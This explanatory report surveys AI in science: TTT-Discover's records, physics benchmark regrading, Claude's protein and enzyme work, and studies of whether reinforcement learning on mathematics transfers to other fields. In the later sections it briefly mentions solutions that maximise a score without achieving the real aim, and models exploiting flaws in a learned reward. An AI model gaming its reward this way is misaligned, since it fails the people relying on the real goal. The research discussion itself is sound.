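In one test problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, the whole numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two groups of equal size, A and B, and every number in B is subtracted from every number in A. The aim is to make the most frequent difference occur as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences. For large n, the most frequent difference must occur at least about 0.379n times, and mathematicians want to know how close to this limit a split can get. TTT-Discover searched for functions that describe good splits, and a short program can calculate the bound that each function proves.

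Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they tried. The fixed model in this table is gpt-oss-120b, which made the same number of attempts without training or reusing earlier solutions:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Fixed model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
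| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program TriMul on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,532 | None | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
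| Scheduling contest, millions of points (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | None | 0.62 | 0.71 |

On Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover's gain over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's gain over the best human result. But the fixed model also beat AlphaEvolve, by more than a third as much as TTT-Discover did, so that part of the gain needed no training. The two autocorrelation problems ask for the best constants in inequalities about combining a function with a shifted mirror image of itself. TTT-Discover set a record on one and fell short of AlphaEvolve on the other. A smaller model trained the same way only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

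TriMul is a matrix operation from AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. During training, TTT-Discover timed its TriMul programs only on H100 chips, but they also beat the best human entries on three other types of chip. The organisers of the TriMul contest said the method resembled the best human solution but combined more of the steps, so the chip spent less time moving data. They warned that storing some numbers at low precision, which the rules allowed, could cause errors in full-scale use. In a second GPU contest, TTT-Discover's programs were not significantly faster than the best human one.

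TTT-Discover's entries would have won both programming contests, which had already finished. In the geometry contest, it started with another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth, and improved it to score 65 points more than the human winner, a margin of about 0.01%. In the scheduling contest, it started from scratch.

Single-cell measurements are noisy because the equipment misses many of the molecules that show which genes a cell is using. No one knows the true counts, so the benchmark randomly divides the observed molecules into two parts, lets a program clean up one part and compares the result with the other part. TTT-Discover trained on data from the pancreas and improved the scores on two other datasets. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, noted that a better score may not lead to new biological insight, and wanted to see the program tested on tasks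 that biologists care about.

### What training adds to a fixed model

The table above compares two systems that differ in both training and search. To separate the two, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran further versions on TriMul with the same number of attempts. They timed these programs on their own H100 chips, where the best human program took 1,371 microseconds:

| Training | Starting points | Fastest program, microseconds |
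|---|---|---|
| Favours the best attempts | Earlier solutions, by the tree-search rule | 1,203 |
| Maximises the average reward | Earlier solutions, by the tree-search rule | 1,986 |
| None | Earlier solutions, by the tree-search rule | 2,061 |
| Favours the best attempts | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Always from scratch | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, cutting the time by 61% without any training. Training then cut it by another 42%, but only because it favoured the best attempts. Ordinary training on the average reward gave little benefit, as did training that always started from scratch. Only the combination beat the human record. These were single runs on one problem, though, and the weaker versions might have improved with tuning.

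Training mattered less in biology. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, keeps its model fixed and scored 0.70 on the noise-removal task, close to TTT-Discover's 0.71. On Erdős's problem, OpenEvolve did worse than sampling 25,600 times, but its long prompts took up much of the space for answers, so many answers were cut off.

TTT-Discover used nearly the same settings in all four fields, so it is a good example of a method that transfers. But it needs a score that can rise gradually because, like GRPO, it learns nothing when every attempt scores 0.

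### Physics with a marking scheme

A physics problem with a definite answer should also be easy to score. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, showed that the scores on six leading physics benchmarks had been badly wrong. Physicists, most of them at Yale, checked answers that the benchmarks had marked as incorrect. They corrected the marking and repaired or removed faulty questions, with these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

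| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics, undergraduate problems | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench, up to olympiad level | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics, advanced problems | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics questions | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark, theory of solids and liquids | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
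| CritPt, research-level problems | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The model was at fault in only 19 of 308 apparent mistakes. Faulty questions or reference answers caused 194, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. A CritPt question required an energy but did not specify which of two conventions to use, although the results differ by a factor of four.

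Removing questions can raise a score by itself, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. But before the physicists changed any CritPt questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they examined. They used their own reference answers and a different grader, so most of the gap came from the marking.

Such errors would do more harm in training than in a test, because GRPO could make the model less likely to give a correct answer that the grader had rejected.

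The remaining mistakes followed some patterns. In all four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right three numbers but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another problem, it overlooked a special case that the question allowed. It also applied valid results where their assumptions didn't hold.

Results on unpublished problems are similar. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 from colleagues, each about a day's work for a leading expert. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Astra at first seemed to have solved fewer, but it found errors in several of the human solutions.

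All these tests give the model a question to answer. John Sous, who worked on the re-grading, argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field, by guessing a formula with the right symmetry instead of trying to calculate how all the electrons interact. He later won a Nobel Prize for it. A benchmark could test whether a model can check that formula, but it couldn't easily score the decision to look for one.

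Open problems are closer to this kind of work. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents like those that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures, and the agents did not fully solve any of them. Physicists can still get useful work out of a model by checking its output themselves. In an article for Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation and 110 drafts of a paper. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year, but Claude was careless, so Schwartz needed expert knowledge to check it.

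A proof can also matter less to physicists than to mathematicians. The 虎嗅 article *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久?* (2026) says AI had made no widely recognised major discovery in physics by the end of November. It mentions a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between elementary particles. The proof passed review but confirmed what physicists already assumed. AI can produce new proposals for quantum gravity, but neither experiments nor computers can currently check them.

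### When the verifier is a laboratory

In biology, experiments can check many proposals, but far more slowly than AI can produce them. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), also in Chinese, describes an Anthropic project in which Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, about one in 1,500, and 17 of those tested (8%) met the preset standard for binding to another protein. The laboratory results cannot show whether the screening wrongly rejected better designs.

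Slow experiments limit learning even when a laboratory can run many tests at once. Each of TTT-Discover's 50 rounds depends on the results of the previous one, so if a round of experiments took a week, the run would last almost a year. It would also need 121 times as many tests as the protein project ran.

Noise makes the search choose the wrong candidates. Suppose the true quality of n designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the laboratory measures each design m times with random errors of standard deviation σ. The design with the best average measurement then has an expected true quality of

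M(n) / √(1 + σ²/m)

where M(n) is the expected quality of the best of n designs. With σ = 1 and 1,000 designs measured once each, the apparent winner has a true quality of about 2.3, although the best design is at about 3.2. Its measured quality would be about 4.6, twice its true value. If the laboratory used the same 1,000 measurements to test 250 designs four times each, the winner would have a true quality of about 2.5. Testing fewer designs more carefully can therefore beat a wider search, whereas in chess the result of a finished game needs no repetition.

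Repeating a measurement doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. A protein that binds strongly to its target may still be toxic, break down in the body or never reach the diseased tissue. Each of these needs a further test, usually slower and more expensive than the one before. A system that learns only from binding measurements will improve binding but could make the other properties worse.

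### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The agents could compare existing DNA sequences by computer, without waiting for experiments. But the resemblance doesn't show what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October.

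The finding also led to a dispute about credit. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

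If Anthropic's account is complete, two groups found the same system independently, which would make it more likely that the pattern in the DNA is real. If people steered the agents towards the right enzymes, the case is weaker evidence of what search can find by itself. A full record of the prompts and the agents' work could help show how much guidance the agents had. Finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work in either case.

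### More hypotheses than experiments

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey answers are the scientists' own impressions, and a growing backlog may also contain better ideas than before.

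Faster thinking alone has a limited effect when testing takes most of the time. If a project needs four weeks to develop a hypothesis and 20 weeks to test it, making the first stage ten times faster shortens the project from 24 weeks to 20.4, and even an instant hypothesis would save only four weeks.

Optimists reasonably reply that AI can also reduce the number of tests. With a success rate of 8%, a laboratory needs about 12 tests for each protein that works. Doubling the rate would halve that number, even if each test took just as long. Aygün and colleagues also argue that scorable tasks occur in almost every field, because so much of science depends on software that fits models to observations. For example, Dorfman and Brenner describe a program that estimates carbon dioxide levels every ten minutes from weather-satellite data, while the satellite that measures them in detail returns to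 each place only every 16 days. The detailed measurements took years to collect, but a search can score thousands of programs against them.

Sceptics answer that a score is only as good as the scientific judgement behind it. Brenner and colleagues accept much of this. In their replies to the referees, they wrote that inventing a score outside standard machine-learning tasks takes a lot of scientific creativity, and that scientists often have to revise a score after a solution maximises it without achieving the real aim. They also said that much of scientific reasoning is finding the question.

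The evidence supports the optimists on tasks where the score closely matches the goal. Programmers want GPU programs to run faster, and a hospital can use an accurate forecast even if it explains nothing. The sceptics have a stronger case where the score stands in for something nobody has measured, as with cleaned-up cell data or a protein that might become a drug. AI could narrow the gap between the score and the goal by building better simulators, but scientists would still need experiments to find where the simulators are wrong.

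## Whether skills trained in one field carry to others

Nobody can score a legal argument or a treatment plan as reliably as Lean checks a proof. A developer could still train a model on mathematics and hope it also improves at law and medicine. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their results range from clear losses to large gains, partly because they started with different models and marked answers differently.

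### Eighteen existing models and three new ones

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 existing models before and after reinforcement learning. The models' developers had disclosed their training data, so Hu and colleagues could tell which of 16 tests covered a field each model had been trained in. On average, the models' scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in their trained fields and fell by 3.19 in the others.

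A few extreme results affect these averages. Three models lost more than 20 points each outside their trained fields, while one gained 24. The median change was a gain of 1.7 points in trained fields and a loss of 2.5 outside them. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their trained fields.

These models differed in their starting points, data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and used GRPO to train one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, with 40,000 problems each. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 across the other two fields combined. It got better at programming but worse at the knowledge-heavy questions, which cover medicine, law and finance. The programming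 copy also got worse at these questions. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics but worse in its own field.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning each field requires. Mathematics and programming proceed in exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document. This explanation is plausible, but some of the scores are too low to measure reasoning or knowledge. One of the 18 models, which was trained on finance, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the grader was probably rejecting most answers because of their format.

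The effect on other fields also depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, its scores rose by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points in other fields, whereas the earlier model's scores in other fields had fallen. With both models, the change in mathematics was about five points higher than the change in other fields.

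### Mathematics as the best source and the hardest target

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported results for every pairing of four fields: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating questions into database queries. They tested the heavily compressed models from their work on RLVR in the three fields that each had not trained on. Instead of the measured accuracy, they reported a minimum that the true accuracy exceeds with high probability:

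true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of test questions, n is the number of answers per question, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 questions, 64 answers to each, and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 2.4 percentage points.

The largest gain, 25.9 points, was for the mathematics-trained model on general-knowledge questions. This is the difference between the trained model's guaranteed minimum accuracy, about 64%, and the original model's measured accuracy, about 38%. The trained model's measured accuracy would be about 66%, so the measured gain would be roughly 28 points. The guarantee applies only to questions drawn from the same collection as the test.

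Training in mathematics carried over best, with gains in all three other fields. Mathematics was also the hardest field to improve through training in another. Of the three models trained in other fields, one had a guaranteed minimum accuracy in mathematics 4.1 points above the original accuracy, while the other two had minimums 2.8 and 4.0 points below it. A minimum slightly below the original accuracy doesn't prove a loss. The model whose minimum was 2.8 points below had almost the same measured accuracy as before.

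The changes the model learned from mathematics fit into 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, so it must have become better at using or presenting what it already knew. The mathematics and general-knowledge tests both required the final answer in the same kind of box and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens. A model that learned to finish in time and box its answer would score higher on both tests without reasoning any better. Database queries required a different format, and on those every model trained in another field had a guaranteed minimum below 13%.

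### Contest problems or conversation

Training on mathematics usually differs from training on conversation in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts in each run. The prompts were competition problems, questions from the web (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from comparing the final answer with a known one or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which never saw the known answers.

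| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Known answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions | Known answer | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
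| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Skills transferred in both directions, but not equally. Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did. Training on mathematics problems with known answers also improved conversation, but its gain on AlpacaEval 2 was less than half that of chat training. The conversation scores are win rates against another model's answers, as judged by a third model.

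Training on more questions with known answers didn't close that gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained from the same starting point on 230,000 web questions, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on mathematics still helped most with the hardest contest problems. The model trained on questions with known answers solved 14.3% of AIME problems, compared with 11.7% for the chat model.

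The gain in mathematics came mostly from better reasoning rather than better formatting. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while sound solutions with a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to under 1%. Yin and colleagues report no such breakdown for programming, where format may matter more. Before training, the larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval, far below the 4-billion-parameter model. All four kinds of training they tried raised its score to between 84% and 91%. The larger model probably didn't know less about programming than the smaller one, so some of that jump must come from learning how to answer.

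The chat result also doesn't show that practice at casual conversation improves mathematics, because the chat requests covered many subjects and a reward model that has learned people's preferences may favour correct reasoning. Just 1,000 chat prompts produced nearly two-thirds of the gain on MATH-500, which suggests that the training mainly brought out skills the model already had.

### Learning from reward or by imitation

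A developer can also teach a model mathematics by having it imitate a stronger model's solutions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two approaches on the same mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Another imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, including the reasoning. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind:

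| Tests | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Reading, common sense and following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

Both copies improved at mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning also improved on the third group. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own solutions, so it mostly changes how often the model uses words and steps it already favours, whereas imitation pushes the model towards someone else's wording. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed word probabilities less, and that the affected words were often logical connectives such as "But" and "So". Imitation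 changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. In a survey of more than 20 existing models, those trained by reinforcement learning also transferred their skills better, whatever their size.

To compare those models, Huan and colleagues used an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so tests with very low starting scores dominate the index. On the planning test ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the score from 42.6% to 57.7%, a relative gain of 35%. Imitation raised the ACPBench score even more, to about 69%, so the starting model had probably failed to give answers that the grader recognised. On the other reasoning tests,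 reinforcement learning gained an average of 9.5 points, less than half the average when ACPBench is included.

Answer format may also explain part of the losses after imitation. The score on HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions, fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far below chance. Even if format is the cause, the model has lost a useful skill, and users would notice that it can't give a plain yes or no.

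Reinforcement learning can also damage other skills. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* reports that a model Tencent trained only to search the web got better at searching but worse on most general tests, especially in mathematics, science and logic. Tencent then combined the search training with training from four specialist models, one each for mathematics, programming, logic and science. The final model scored higher than the original on a wide range of general tests.

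### Six fields and three games

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems from six fields. The fields are mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out a program's output or input without running it. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, and on the combined 18,000 from all six.

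Training in other fields readily improved scores in mathematics, programming and science, but scores in logic, tables and simulation improved much only when the model trained on the same field. Training on a mixture of fields worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better.

Cheng and colleagues think the text used for the original training explains the difference. It contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out what the model has already learned about them. Logic grids and large tables are rarer, so the model has to learn more from scratch. The researchers did not measure how much of each field the text contained, so this remains a hypothesis. It does fit their finding that training in other fields helped with easy mathematics and programming tests much more than with the AIME or LiveCodeBench,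 a harder programming test.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Training the 7-billion-parameter model mostly on hard mathematics problems, instead of the full range of difficulty, raised its AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who wants the best mathematics model may therefore choose different problems from one who wants the skills to carry over to other fields.

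Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, tried training data with no academic questions at all. Their language models played noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game against themselves, writing out their reasoning before each move. The reward came only at the end of a game. Since the first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, they compared each result with the average for that game and role:

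A = R − b

Here R is the reward and b is its running average for the same role in the same game. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Playing all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests, mostly in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Playing only poker raised it to 43.4%, and imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found that the models used the same methods in games and mathematics, such as dividing a problem into cases and calculating expected values.

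Yin and colleagues used the same starting model, which allows a rough comparison. Its MATH-500 score rose 4.8 points after training on games, 7.6 after training on chat and 8.2 after training on mathematics with known answers. The experiments used different settings, but if training on three small games can produce more than half the gain from mathematics training, much of that gain must come from something more general than mathematical technique.

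### What can produce or hide transfer

A model may need to learn a general habit only once. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score by 10.5 points, but it raised that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, by only 2.0. Hu and colleagues found little transfer in their main experiment, which started from a model that had already learned to reason. Studies that start from a base model may therefore overestimate how much a finished assistant would gain from more training in mathematics.

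Answer format can raise or lower a model's score on a test in another field. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a set of medical questions correctly but puts only half of those answers in the required form, so it scores 35%. If training on mathematics leads it to use the required form every time, its score doubles without any improvement in medicine. If the training instead makes it end every reply with a number, a grader looking for "yes" or "no" may reject correct answers. Researchers can separate formatting errors from real mistakes by reading the answers marked wrong, as Yin and colleagues did for MATH-500.

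*Contamination*, the presence of test questions in a model's original training data, causes a similar problem. A model may have seen 40 of a test's 100 questions with their answers but reproduce only ten of those answers when it responds quickly. Any training that makes it take longer might help it reproduce another 20, raising its score by 20 points without any new skill. Contamination can also hide a real gain, because if the model already reproduced all 40 answers, better reasoning could improve its results only on the other 60.

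Cheng and colleagues found possible signs of such memorising while preparing Guru. On some problems, a weaker model gave the reference answer more often than a much stronger one. They suspected that those answers were wrong and that the weaker model had memorised them, so they removed the problems. The safest tests are newer than the model. Yin and colleagues included the 2026 AIME, which took place after the Qwen3 models were released, but they averaged its results with those from 2024 and 2025.

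A larger model has more knowledge that training can bring out, but it may have little room to improve on an easy test. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern of transfer in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger versions of a model gained more in the fields they were trained in, without a matching gain in other fields. None of these experiments used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones. Those models have also trained on so many fields that few are left for testing transfer.

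### Do all abilities rise together?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued that abilities in the company's leading models improve together. It reports that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including those that are harder to measure, such as code quality and how often Claude succeeds at open-ended tasks. It gives this as one reason that progress is unlikely to stall soon.

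Toby Ord, by contrast, expects performance to improve less on tasks whose results can't be checked than on tasks with a clear test, and possibly to level off at a lower point.

Anthropic's evidence includes tasks with different kinds of check:

| Task | Who or what judges success | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a small AI training program run faster | A clock and correctness tests | About 3 times faster (May 2025) | About 52 times faster (April 2026) |
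| The most open-ended programming tasks | A Claude model | About 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | A Claude model that knows how the session ended | 51% (model of November 2025) | 64% (model of April 2026) |

The last row covers 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, so it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. All three rows show progress, but in different units, so they can't show whether the abilities improved at the same rate.

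The evidence also comes from a narrow range of work. An open-ended programming task often has a clear test at the end, even if nobody specified the steps to get there. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one debugging setting and confirmed that changing it worked. Legal advice and business plans can't be confirmed this way. Anthropic also says Claude is still well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

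Even if the abilities have improved together so far, Ord could be right about where they level off. Two abilities could both start at 2%, nearly double with each new model at first, and then follow S-shaped curves that level off at 95% for one and 60% for the other. They would be at 14% and 13% after three models, too close for any benchmark to reliably tell apart, but at 91% and 58% after ten.

Yin and colleagues' results support Ord on a small scale, since conversation scores stayed low when the reward came from known answers, even with 46 times as many questions. But training with a reward model roughly doubled the best AlpacaEval 2 score from training on known answers. The limit therefore depended on the reward as well as the task, and developers can use better rewards as they find them. It is less clear how far this works for tasks on which even experts disagree, because a model can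 exploit flaws in a learned reward.

### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on a broader range of work than programming. It gives them freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

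This is strong evidence that recent progress extends beyond problems with a known answer, and it counts against a strict version of Ord's view in which such work hardly improves. But we can't tell from the index whether skills learned from mathematics or programming caused the rise. Between the two results, developers changed the original training, the reinforcement learning, the tools available to the agents and the amount of test-time compute. They haven't disclosed which tasks the models practised. If a laboratory trained its model on similar freelance projects and had people or other models grade the results, the method would have worked for this kind of work, but the gain would be weak evidence that skills carry over from other fields.

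The index also counts only complete successes, which can make steady progress look sudden. If a project had 20 independent parts that all had to be good enough, increasing the success rate for each part from about 83% to 96% would produce the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

A model that excels at checkable problems doesn't necessarily score well on the index. In Anthropic's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, although it translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure how well skills transfer. OpenAI's statement that it used a general method for the 2025 Olympiad doesn't settle the question either. A laboratory could provide much better evidence by training a copy of a leading model further, only on mathematics and programming, and publishing its index scores from before and after.
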